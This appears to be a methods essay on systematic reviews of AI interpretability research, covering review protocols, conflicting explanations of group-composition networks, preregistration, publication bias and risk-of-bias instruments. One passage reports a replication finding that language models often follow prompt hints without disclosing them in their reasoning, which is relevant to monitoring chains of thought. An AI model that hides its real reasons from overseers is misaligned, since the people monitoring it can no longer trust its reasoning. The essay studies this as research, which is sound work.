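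A protocol for the erasure question could admit any study, published or not, that meets three conditions. The researchers must have trained the classifier without a penalty or reward on its attention weights. They must have erased hidden states on texts the model had not seen in training. And they must have either reported results for a random erasure order in the same model or released enough code for the reviewers to calculate them. These rules would exclude both papers that started the dispute, because neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter ran this test.

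The primary outcome would be the share of a text's hidden states that researchers have to erase before the model's decision changes. A text would count as 100% if the decision never changes. For each model, the reviewers would subtract the average share under the attention order from the average under the random order. Naming one primary outcome in advance stops them from later choosing the most striking of several outcomes. A comparison with the gradient order could be a secondary outcome.

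The reviewers would also choose their subgroups in advance, separating encoders that mix information between words from those that do not, and tasks with one text from tasks with two. For tasks with two texts, they would record whether the second text can reach the final layer without going through the attention weights, because this difference explained the conflicting results on SNLI.

Reviewers also have to decide what would count against the claim. Suppose they judge that a difference below ten percentage points is too small to matter to a developer. If the pooled difference for recurrent classifiers is clearly below ten points, the claim fails for those classifiers, even if the difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. If the attention ranking does better than a random order but worse than the gradient ranking in most models, it is informative, but developers have a better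 option.

Anyone who wrote this protocol today would already know the famous results, and I chose the subgroups above because of them.

The old studies therefore cannot serve as an independent test of whether those subgroups matter. The reviewers could run such a test with little effort by training new classifiers and applying the same rules to them.

### Two explanations of the same small network

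A dispute over much smaller networks shows how far a protocol could help. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on group composition. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Their main example was the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings, a and b, and has to output the single reordering, ab, that combines them. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one.

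The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b. It outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is called ReLU.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network uses representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g of the group, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. An irreducible representation is one that mathematicians cannot split into smaller ones. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

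1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

The evidence was substantial. Two irreducible representations accounted for almost all the variation in the input weights, and their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the larger representation's ρ(ab) directions from the hidden layer raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference. Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in seven groups and two architectures. The evidence was weakest for the multiplication step. In the main cluster of neurons,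 ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, and the team did not show in detail how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons assigned only a few distinct values to the 120 reorderings, and that these values matched cosets. For example, the 24 reorderings that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another. The other 96 fall into four sets of 24, according to where they send object 1. These five sets are the cosets of the subgroup.

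In one example, a neuron assigns 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to each of its two inputs according to the input's coset. The two numbers sum to zero exactly when the combined reordering sends object 1 to position 5, so a positive output rules that out. There are 25 pairings of object and position, and enough neurons of this kind can identify the answer by elimination.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six. More than 99% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets. The team chose the best fit for each neuron from every possible subgroup (156 of them for five objects), which could make a random neuron appear more concentrated than it is. But most neurons fitted so precisely that this choice cannot explain the result. When the team removed the neurons that did not fit, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

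They also intervened on the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it intact. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they thought the representation algorithm did not predict. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is a single number. They argued that the outputs correlated with traces only because the network was counting shared cosets, which gives similar numbers.

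### How the two explanations fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. The networks had learned small sets of vectors that the representation's matrices only shuffle. For five objects, the simplest such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each reordering of the objects shuffles the vectors in the same way.

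A neuron's response to the left input x has the form bᵀρ(x)a, where b is a vector from the set and a is now a fixed direction. The response is built from the entries of a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Many reorderings have the same effect on b, so the response is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that a function has this form exactly when it has both properties, so both earlier teams had described the individual neurons correctly.

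Neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues showed that for inputs x and y, one group of neurons gives a possible answer z the score

score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′)),

where the sum covers every pair of vectors b and b′ in the set. If z is correct, ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) is the identity matrix, so the first factor is just the similarity between b and b′. That similarity is greatest when b and b′ are the same vector, but the ReLU factor is then zero, so the network never subtracts the largest similarities. A wrong z shuffles the vectors, and some of the large similarities do get subtracted. For certain representations, Wu and colleagues proved that the correct answer always gets the highest score.

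This account also explains why networks in the first paper learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

Wu and colleagues evaluated the explanations by turning them into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than it takes to try every input. On 100 networks trained on five objects, their own explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4% and took about a third of that time. The guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for the rest, many of which visibly departed from the proposed structure. The coset explanation gave a guarantee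 of zero every time, but this is weak evidence against it, since Wu and colleagues had to choose how to turn an informal description into a proof.

In their most damaging test, a null control, they repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that could supply useful cosets, so the networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The interventions still had the same effects. Reversing one sign reduced accuracy to zero, reversing both preserved it, and taking the absolute value lowered the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. The original results were therefore little evidence for the coset algorithm in particular.

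A later theoretical result strengthens part of the reconciliation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a two-layer network trained on every pair of elements, each neuron almost surely converges to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The networks in the proof square each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU, and the theorem does not derive the coset pattern.

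### Whether a protocol would have settled the dispute

The two teams used the same task and architecture but measured different properties of the neurons, and each took its own property as evidence for a complete algorithm. It is therefore misleading to attribute the conflict, as Lan and colleagues do, to inconsistent methods that made the papers incomparable.

A protocol with a row for the kind of claim would probably have exposed this. Reviewers would have recorded one claim about what the weights contain and another about how the network computes its answer. The two findings about the weights were compatible, but both papers had gaps on the computation, and a reviewer looking for a direct test of the multiplication step would have noticed how little evidence there was. Filling in the comparator row would have led reviewers to ask whether the interventions gave different results in a network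 that could not use cosets, which they could have tested themselves.

Stander and colleagues did something like a small review when they went through the rival paper's four lines of evidence and asked whether cosets could explain each one. Independent reviewers would have been more likely to ask whether the rival paper's explanation could account for the coset evidence.

No protocol, however, could have found the shuffled vectors. Wu and colleagues found them by examining the weights further and guessing one relationship by analogy with earlier work on modular addition. A review in early 2024 could have concluded that both descriptions of the neurons were well supported but that neither algorithm was established. That conclusion would have been more accurate than either paper's, though less informative than the eventual answer.

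### Registering a review and registering an experiment

Registering a review means making a dated copy of its protocol public. Medical reviewers often use a registry called PROSPERO. Registering a review cannot correct selective reporting in the studies it collects. To prevent that, the original researchers must preregister their experiments, which means recording their hypotheses and analysis plans before they see the data. Interpretability reviewers who rerun experiments would need to register the review and preregister the experiments.

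The best evidence that preregistration matters comes from outside AI. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which could explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

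Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. Workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 reviewed proposals before the researchers ran their experiments. In natural language processing, *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposes questions for researchers to answer in advance. At least one team has preregistered a study of circuits. This is too little experience to show whether preregistration makes findings in these fields more reliable.

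Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) set out objections in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. Preregistration might push the field towards confirming hypotheses at the expense of exploration, make researchers less willing to take risks, and encourage them to register ideas just to claim them. Researchers can also run an experiment first and register it afterwards, which is especially easy when an experiment takes only an afternoon.

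The objection about exploration is reasonable in interpretability. Stander and colleagues discovered the coset pattern by looking closely at activations, and they could not have registered a hypothesis they did not yet have. They could have registered the next stage, when they checked the pattern across many networks. Registering that stage would not have fixed the problem with their interventions. The results matched their predictions, but networks using a different algorithm would have passed the same tests. A useful registration would also have included the rival explanation's predictions.

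### Casper's predictions about sparse autoencoders

Forecasts can serve as informal preregistration. On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about the next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the AI company Anthropic. SAEs are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The full list of predictions is still on the page of the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

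Casper gave probabilities of 80% to 99% to three kinds of demonstration, such as people judging whether features look coherent. Casper gave 5% to 25% to the other seven, which were mostly practical uses such as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour or detecting anomalies. For several of these, Casper specified a rival method that the SAE would have to beat.

The paper came out later that month. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) judged that it had done the first three things and none of the other seven. Casper scored the paper by adding 1 − p points for each thing it did and subtracting p for each it did not, where p was the predicted probability of that thing. The total was −0.74, and Casper wrote that the paper had underperformed expectations.

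The score of −0.74 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is just the difference between the three events that happened and the 3.74 that Casper's probabilities add up to. If the ten events were independent, Casper's forecasts implied about a one-in-three chance that none of the seven unlikely ones would happen. The paper did roughly what Casper had predicted. The stronger criticism is that it did not compare SAEs with other ways of doing the same practical job, and Casper had made clear beforehand that this comparison was what mattered.

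The exercise also lacked some safeguards of a real protocol. Casper wrote the criteria, made the forecasts and judged the outcome. One commenter thought Anthropic's experiments steering a model with SAE features should count as a practical task. Casper replied that the experiments had no baseline and that the researchers had not fixed the edits in advance. More precise criteria might have avoided the disagreement. The predictions were also about what Anthropic would publish, and a method might pass a test that the paper leaves out.

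The Manifold market partly addressed this with the question of whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Its creator resolved it to "no" after presuming that this had not happened and inviting objections, which is much less thorough than a systematic search. The result also doesn't show whether researchers had achieved three of the ten or seven.

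## Finding studies and estimating what is missing

Once the protocol is written, reviewers have to find every study that meets its conditions and estimate what is missing because it was never published. Medical reviewers have standard tools for both tasks, but only the search tools work well in interpretability.

### Building and reporting a search

Reviewers turn each part of their question into a group of synonyms. For the protocol's question about erasing hidden states in order of attention, a first attempt might be:

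("attention weights" OR "attention scores") AND (erase OR remove OR mask OR ablate) AND (classifier OR classification)

A record must match at least one term in every group. Reviewers usually prefer an overly broad search, because they can discard an irrelevant abstract in seconds but will not see a study the search missed. They test the terms by checking whether the search returns studies they already know are eligible. If this search missed Serrano and Smith's study, which used the test in question, the terms would be too narrow.

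Finding studies is harder in interpretability because researchers use several names for the same operation. Barez and colleagues note that the field does not even use "concept" and "feature" consistently. Citation chasing helps because it does not depend on vocabulary. Reviewers read the reference lists of the included studies and look up later papers that cite them. They can still miss a study that has no citation links to the others.

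Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, followed the whole procedure for a large machine-learning topic, which was how AI systems choose the part of a network, the model or the agent that handles each input. They searched six sources, including the preprint server arXiv. Reviewers report such a search in a PRISMA flow diagram, which gives the number of records at each stage and the reasons for exclusions. The main numbers from this review were:

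| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Returned by the searches | 31,132 |
| Duplicates removed | 17,248 |
| Unique records screened | 13,884 |
| Still included when the team tightened a rule | 6,878 |
| Included after full-text checks, then used for citation chasing | 2,746 |
| Included in the final review | 2,289 |

Two reviewers judged each record without seeing each other's decisions, and a third settled the 1,040 disagreements. The two agreed on 92.5% of records, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

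κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which was about 50%. That gives κ = 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. A high κ shows that the reviewers applied the rules consistently, although both could have misread a rule in the same way.

During the review, the team tightened its rule to exclude applications that used a routing method without testing it. It did this before extracting any results and published both wordings, so readers can judge the change.

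### Evidence outside journals

A search limited to journals and conferences would miss a lot of interpretability research. Google DeepMind, for example, published its negative results on SAEs in a blog post. Anthropic's website hosts a PDF of commentaries on the company's research by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, which includes an independent replication by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. Other evidence appears in system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's abilities and risks. Lan and colleagues write that useful criticisms and small replications are scattered across Discord servers and Twitter threads, which their owners may delete.

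In a dispute about introspection in language models, a search limited to papers would have found a successful replication but missed a failed one. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models could sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers had injected into their activations. Two later tests on the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, reached opposite conclusions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, broadly replicated the effect. Depending on the layer, the model reported an injection in 4% to 32% of coherent answers and named the right concept in 1% to 13%. It reported none in 50 trials without an injection. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, describes a null result.

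With both reports, reviewers could look for the reason they conflict. Lederman and Mahowald tried nine injection strengths on Llama but kept only the four that met two conditions, one of which was a peak detection rate of at least 25%. They disclosed this, but selecting settings partly by their results makes detection look more common than it was across all nine. The forum author used a stricter criterion for success and a version of the model compressed to eight-bit numbers. Reviewers would want the results for every strength, scored by both criteria for success.

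Mai and colleagues give two other good reasons to include unreviewed sources. Peer review often takes 6 to 18 months, by which time a finding about AI may be out of date, and preprints can reduce the bias towards positive results. Their main conclusions held when they restricted the analysis to peer-reviewed studies, so including preprints seems to have done little harm.

The case against including unreviewed reports is that the work may not have been checked by anyone outside the team. Mai and colleagues excluded 14 reports that their authors or the preprint server had withdrawn, nine of them for errors in methods or results. Companies also have an interest in how their own models appear. Some authors do not want readers to rely on a result yet. In one note in Anthropic's online Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers ask readers to treat it like a colleague's preliminary findings at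 a lab meeting.

Peer review is not a dependable filter either, since both of the conflicting papers on group composition passed it. A reasonable rule would be to include a source, wherever it appeared, if:

1. it describes the model, method and comparison well enough for someone with access to the model to repeat the test;
2. it gives a numerical result that answers the review question; and
3. the reviewers can save a dated copy.

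Reviewers would judge the risk of bias the same way for every source, then report the overall result with and without the unreviewed sources. They would separately list sources that fail the first or second condition, because even a vague report of a failed experiment hints that evidence is missing.

The dated copy matters because papers change. In an earlier version of their preprint, Lederman and Mahowald argued that the model had direct access to its internal states at some layers. Their evidence was that it reported injections into itself more often than into another model. They then found that the question about the other model had used a much longer prompt, and that equally long prompts about the model itself also lowered the reporting rate. They now have less confidence in their original interpretation, so a reviewer who had extracted only the first version would overstate their support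 for it.

Titles also change, so reviewers can count a study twice. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) states its central claim in nearly the same words as *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML. They are almost certainly two versions of one study.

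### When ten papers are not ten tests

Separate studies can also overlap so much that they provide little independent evidence. The standard example is research on how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, performs a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". After Wang and colleagues published a circuit (a subset of the model's components said to carry out the task), many researchers tried their own methods on the same model and task because they could compare their results with the published circuit.

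Ten such papers may tell readers a lot about GPT-2 small, but much less about language models in general. A standard formula for correlated data gives a rough idea of how much less:

effective number of studies = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of studies and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, ten papers provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more papers could never bring the total above 2. Nobody knows the true ρ for this literature, so the formula is more useful as a warning against treating papers as independent than as a way to correct for their correlation.

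How much an overlap between studies matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only about GPT-2 small, using that model in every study does no harm, but a bug in a shared code library could cause errors in all of them. If the claim is about language models in general, the shared model is probably the bigger problem.

Results from many models are not necessarily independent either. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* describes a replication of another of Lindsey's experiments. When told to think about a word while copying an unrelated sentence, a model represents that word more strongly in its activations than when told not to think about it. The effect appeared in all 14 models tested, but these came from only three families, and the experiment reused Lindsey's words and sentences. If those words were unusually easy to detect, all 14 results would be affected. Lederman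 and Mahowald reduced this risk in their study by adding 771 concepts to Lindsey's 50, although they built on another researcher's code. Reviewers should record the model family, test items, code and team for every study so that they can identify results that could share a source of error.

### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

Publication bias occurs when a study's results affect whether researchers or journals publish it. Medical reviewers look for it with a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. Small studies scatter widely at the bottom and large ones cluster at the top, so a complete set of studies should look like an upside-down funnel. If small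 studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, one of the bottom corners will be empty.

Egger's regression tests for this asymmetry by fitting a line through the studies:

yᵢ / sᵢ = a + b × (1 / sᵢ) + error

Here yᵢ is the effect in study i and sᵢ is its standard error. Multiplying by sᵢ gives yᵢ = b + a × sᵢ, plus error. So b is the effect expected from a perfectly precise study, and a is how much the reported effect grows as studies become less precise. If a is clearly different from zero, the funnel is asymmetric. Reviewers seldom run the test on fewer than ten studies, because it would miss most real asymmetry.

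Both tools rely on precise results taking more effort to get than imprecise ones. A large clinical trial takes years and involves many people, so somebody will probably publish it whatever it finds, while a small one can easily go unpublished. In interpretability, running more prompts takes little effort, and going from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error of a 50% success rate from 5 percentage points to 0.5. A team with a disappointing result has hardly any more reason to publish it after 10,000 prompts than after 100.

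Funnel plots and Egger's regression can miss publication bias when studies are about equally precise. Suppose 20 teams each test a method on a different model, using 10,000 prompts. The method's true effect averages zero across models, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Only the teams that find a positive effect publish, so about ten papers appear, with an average effect of 8 points and standard errors of about half a point. That average is entirely due to publication bias. But the funnel plot has no empty corner, because all the points are at about the same height, and Egger's regression can't detect the bias, because it relies on differences in precision between studies.

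The plot can also give a false alarm. Large models are expensive to run, so teams may use fewer prompts on them. If a method works better on large models, the plot will then be lopsided even though nobody has hidden any results.

The rule that each trained model counts once partly fixes this, because standard errors then reflect the variation between models, and a team can shrink them only by testing more models. But reviewers cannot calculate such a standard error for a study of one model, and the estimate is very unreliable for a study of two or three.

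### Measured evidence from machine learning

The clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from research on solving the equations of fluid flow. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every article that both used machine learning to solve these equations and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning beat the standard method, four reported that it did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

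That imbalance could exist without researchers hiding failures if machine learning is really better. But 60 of the 76 papers in which machine learning won used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough machine-learning solver with a slow, accurate standard one, although the standard solver could have run faster at lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. They mostly chose highly cited articles, so that proportion may not hold for the rest. Still, if the standard method often wins fair comparisons, it is hard to believe that only four teams ever saw machine learning lose one.

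*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) examines studies that apply machine learning to other sciences. Across these studies, reported accuracy falls as sample size rises, although more data should not make a properly trained model worse. The paper attributes this to publication bias and overfitting (learning quirks of the data that do not generalise), both of which have more effect in small samples. Egger's regression detects this kind of pattern but could not separate the two causes.

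There seems to be no comparable count for interpretability, but reviewers could make one. *Distilling Information from a Flood* (Henderson and Brunskill, 2018) notes that researchers have an incentive to find conditions in which a baseline performs poorly. If that happens often, a method should score better in papers by its inventors than in papers that use it as a baseline. Reviewers could compare the two sets of scores on the same model and task without relying on standard errors. A gap would not prove selective reporting, because inventors may also be more skilled at using their own method.

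### Recovering the missing results

A registry of planned experiments would let reviewers count those that never led to a paper, but interpretability researchers have registered too few for this to help yet. Registered reports would prevent experiments from going unpublished. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that early feedback on experimental plans would be especially valuable in machine learning, because computing is expensive.

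Reviewers can look for unregistered experiments by asking each team which other models, tasks and settings it tried and what happened. Teams with embarrassing results may be less likely to answer. Some journals accept replications or negative results, and Lan and colleagues propose a shared reviewing platform for results too small for a paper.

Replication projects can fill some of the remaining gaps. The University of Chicago's XLab runs the Second Look Fellowship, whose fellows replicate influential AI safety papers. It follows *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, in which Zephaniah Roe proposed rebuilding each experiment from the paper's description and then checking for problems such as missing baselines or effects limited to one model. Roe expected most replications to succeed with at most minor problems, and promised to attach the original authors' comments if they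 and the replicators could not agree.

The 14-model test of internal state control was one of these replications. It used a stricter baseline than Lindsey's and still found the effect, even in a model with 270 million parameters. Since the effect showed no clear trend with size, the replicators suspect that it comes from a simple attention mechanism rather than an ability to reflect on one's own thoughts. Another replication, Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested whether models reveal in their written reasoning that they followed a hint in the prompt. The 11 models, from six families, often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but followed hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate. This supported an earlier finding from Google's Gemini models.

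These successes do not show what share of AI safety research would replicate. Roe chooses papers partly for their influence and for how unlikely they seem to replicate, so the sample is far from random. To estimate that share for their own topic, reviewers should choose papers at random from their search results.

Reviewers can also fill gaps by running their own preregistered experiments on open models. When outsiders cannot access a proprietary model's activations, reviewers have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

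## Judging the risk of bias in one study

Once reviewers have gathered the studies, they must decide how much to trust each result. A precise result can still be wrong, for example if almost any heat map would have passed the researchers' test. Medical reviewers look for such flaws with risk-of-bias instruments, which are structured sets of questions about how researchers produced a result.

### How the instruments work

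The standard instrument for randomised trials is Cochrane's RoB 2. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in a review of remote therapies for alcohol and drug problems. RoB 2 has five domains, each covering one source of bias: the randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, the measurement of the outcome, and the choice of which result to report. Within each domain, reviewers answer several signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm then turns the answers into a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

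One signalling question is whether the measurement of the outcome could have differed between the groups. In some of the therapies, patients kept track of their own drinking, so they could probably recall it more accurately than patients in the control group. D'Souza and colleagues therefore answered "yes" or "probably yes" when a trial of one of these therapies relied on patients' own reports, which allowed them to judge the risk of bias as high. Answering this general question required knowledge of the particular therapies.

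The overall judgement depends mostly on the weakest domain. Under the rule in *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport*, a result is at low risk of bias only if every domain is at low risk, and at high risk if any domain is at high risk or several domains raise some concerns.

Reviewers apply RoB 2 to a single result because one trial can measure relapse with a urine test and days of drinking with a questionnaire, and the two results can have different risks of bias. This matters even more in interpretability, where a paper often reports several different experiments. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but rejected their search for alternative attention weights, and a single rating for the whole paper would hide that difference.

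Two reviewers normally rate each result independently, then discuss their disagreements or ask a third person to decide. Hooijmans, Rovers and colleagues (2014), in *SYRCLE’s risk of bias tool for animal studies*, advise against adding the judgements up into a score, because this means giving each judgement a weight, and the weights are hard to justify. With a score, a probing study that lacked a control could regain the lost points by releasing its code.

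### What carries over from other fields

RoB 2's first two domains are of little use in interpretability, since researchers can run the same model on the same prompt with and without a change. The domain on missing data is relevant, though. Lederman and Mahowald's study of introspection calculated detection rates as shares of the model's coherent answers. If a stronger injection makes more answers incoherent, it also changes which answers are included in the rate.

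The instrument from Hooijmans and colleagues adapts an earlier Cochrane tool to animal experiments. Some of its ten items are specific to animals. For example, reviewers check whether researchers placed the cages at random, because the top of a rack can be 5°C warmer than the bottom. But three of its concerns apply well to neural networks:

- If mice in one cage share a treated diet, the cage is the experimental unit and the individual mouse is not, just as a model counts once however many prompts it receives.
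- The person who measures the outcome should not know which animals received the treatment. Someone judging whether heat maps look sensible should likewise not know which maps came from a trained network.
- Researchers should pick animals for measurement at random. Interpretability researchers often pick the examples they display by hand.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) presents an instrument for assessing models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. It has 16 signalling questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, and only the second set concerns risk of bias. Separating the two also makes sense for interpretability, because researchers can train a probe badly and still test it fairly, or the reverse.

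Two of the questions on evaluation apply to probes almost unchanged. One is whether information leaked from the training data into the test data, as would happen if near-copies of the same sentence appeared in both. The other is whether researchers who evaluated a model by resampling their data repeated every step of its development on each resample. If a team trains a probe on each of 40 layers and reports the best probe's accuracy on the same data it used to choose the layer, that accuracy will be too high, because the best probe scored highest partly by chance.

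### A six-domain instrument from machine learning

Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, built a risk-of-bias instrument for a review of whether language models can replace specialised models for data such as tables, graphs and time series. Medical instruments do not fit the review's evidence, which consists of comparisons between computer systems. A review of interpretability claims would face a similar problem. Rezaee rated each of 43 studies in six domains, giving 258 ratings.

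| Domain | Question | Low | High | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline adequacy | Did the study include a well-tuned specialised model? | 21 | 6 | 16 |
| Information parity | Did both systems have the same relevant information? | 12 | 4 | 27 |
| Budget parity | Did the researchers match or report computing, model size or data? | 4 | 2 | 37 |
| Contamination control | Did they address overlap between test and training data? | 4 | 1 | 38 |
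| Construct validity | Did they measure the claimed property itself? | 15 | 4 | 24 |
| Evaluative independence | Did anyone other than the method's inventors produce evidence? | 26 | 17 | 0 |
| All domains | | 82 (32%) | 34 (13%) | 142 (55%) |

*Ratings from Rezaee; questions paraphrased.*

The most important figure is the 55% rated unclear. Rezaee used "unclear" when the sources did not contain enough information for a judgement, so the rating describes the reporting rather than the quality of the experiments. The high-risk share could be anywhere from 13%, if all the unclear ratings turned out to be low risk, to 68%, if they all turned out to be high risk, so the 13% is not a sound estimate of how much of this research is flawed.

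The pattern across domains supports this reading. Half of the high ratings are for independence, which a reader can usually judge by comparing lists of authors. In the other five domains, 66% of the ratings are unclear. A study could be rated high for contamination only if a later audit had found it, and audits are rare. Rezaee describes one case, the language model Tabula-8B. Its developers reported that it beat strong rivals on tables by 5 to 15 percentage points. A later analysis found test data in its training data, and also found that a version of the same base model with no training on tables reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy.

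Rezaee rated only three of the 43 studies at low risk of bias in at least four domains and at high risk in none. All three either removed a component to see whether it mattered or re-examined other people's results. No one else rated the studies, so it is unknown how far a second rater would have agreed.

When a large share of ratings are "unclear", an instrument can be nearly useless for comparing studies. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used an older version of PROBAST partly for this reason, since the newer one was expected to record mostly what authors had failed to report. Interpretability reviewers have a better option, because they can often find random seeds, data splits and discarded settings in released code, and can sometimes run a missing control themselves. They should publish the ratings from before and after these checks, so that readers can see how much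 the papers left out. If some ratings remain unclear, reviewers can repeat the synthesis without those studies and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Saliency maps and the need for a null control

The dispute over saliency maps shows why a risk-of-bias instrument for interpretability needs a domain on null controls, and also how a null control can mislead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) randomized the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are gone. Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed this test. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized.

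They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise each picture's label but cannot learn what a bird looks like, so a saliency map that still neatly outlines the bird is not showing learned evidence of a bird. As a further control, they used an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using any network, and many of the saliency maps resembled its output. Leavitt and Morcos point out that gradient-based methods naturally emphasise edges and people's eyes are drawn to them, which would explain why the maps looked convincing whatever the network had learned.

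Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of tasks had confounded the comparison. Suppose every image shows one object on a plain background. A trained network's map may highlight the object because the network relies on it, while a random network's map highlights it because there is nothing else in the picture. The resemblance between the maps does not prove that the method is insensitive to the network. Yona and Greenfeld built simple tasks and found that some of the original conclusions might reflect the tasks more than the methods. A good null control therefore needs images in which the evidence the network uses is away from the most eye-catching object.

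Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test ranked explanation methods differently from tests of whether highlighted pixels affect the output. They showed that uninformative maps of noise, with no correlation between pixels, score very well because one set of noise never resembles another. They also showed that when only the upper layers are random, channels with large activations below them are still likely to contribute strongly to the output. A faithful map should then change only in part, but the test penalises it for the part that stays the same.

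This second argument depends on the lower layers keeping their trained weights, so it does little to defend a method whose maps stay the same when the entire network is randomised. Together, the three papers support a narrower conclusion than any would alone. A map that stays the same under full randomisation deserves suspicion, provided the task could have revealed a difference. If the map does change, that is only very weak evidence for the method, and the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods. Reviewers therefore need to ask both whether the researchers ran a null control and whether it could have exposed a useless method.

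### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the case for null controls to most of the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Regions of its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis tested a great many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

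Researchers have reported that saliency maps, probes, circuits and sparse autoencoders can produce seemingly meaningful results even in neural networks with random weights. Correcting for multiple tests removes the easiest cases. In the harder ones, the result is well above chance, but a random network would give much the same one.

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons* is to apply the method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, then calculate

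p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

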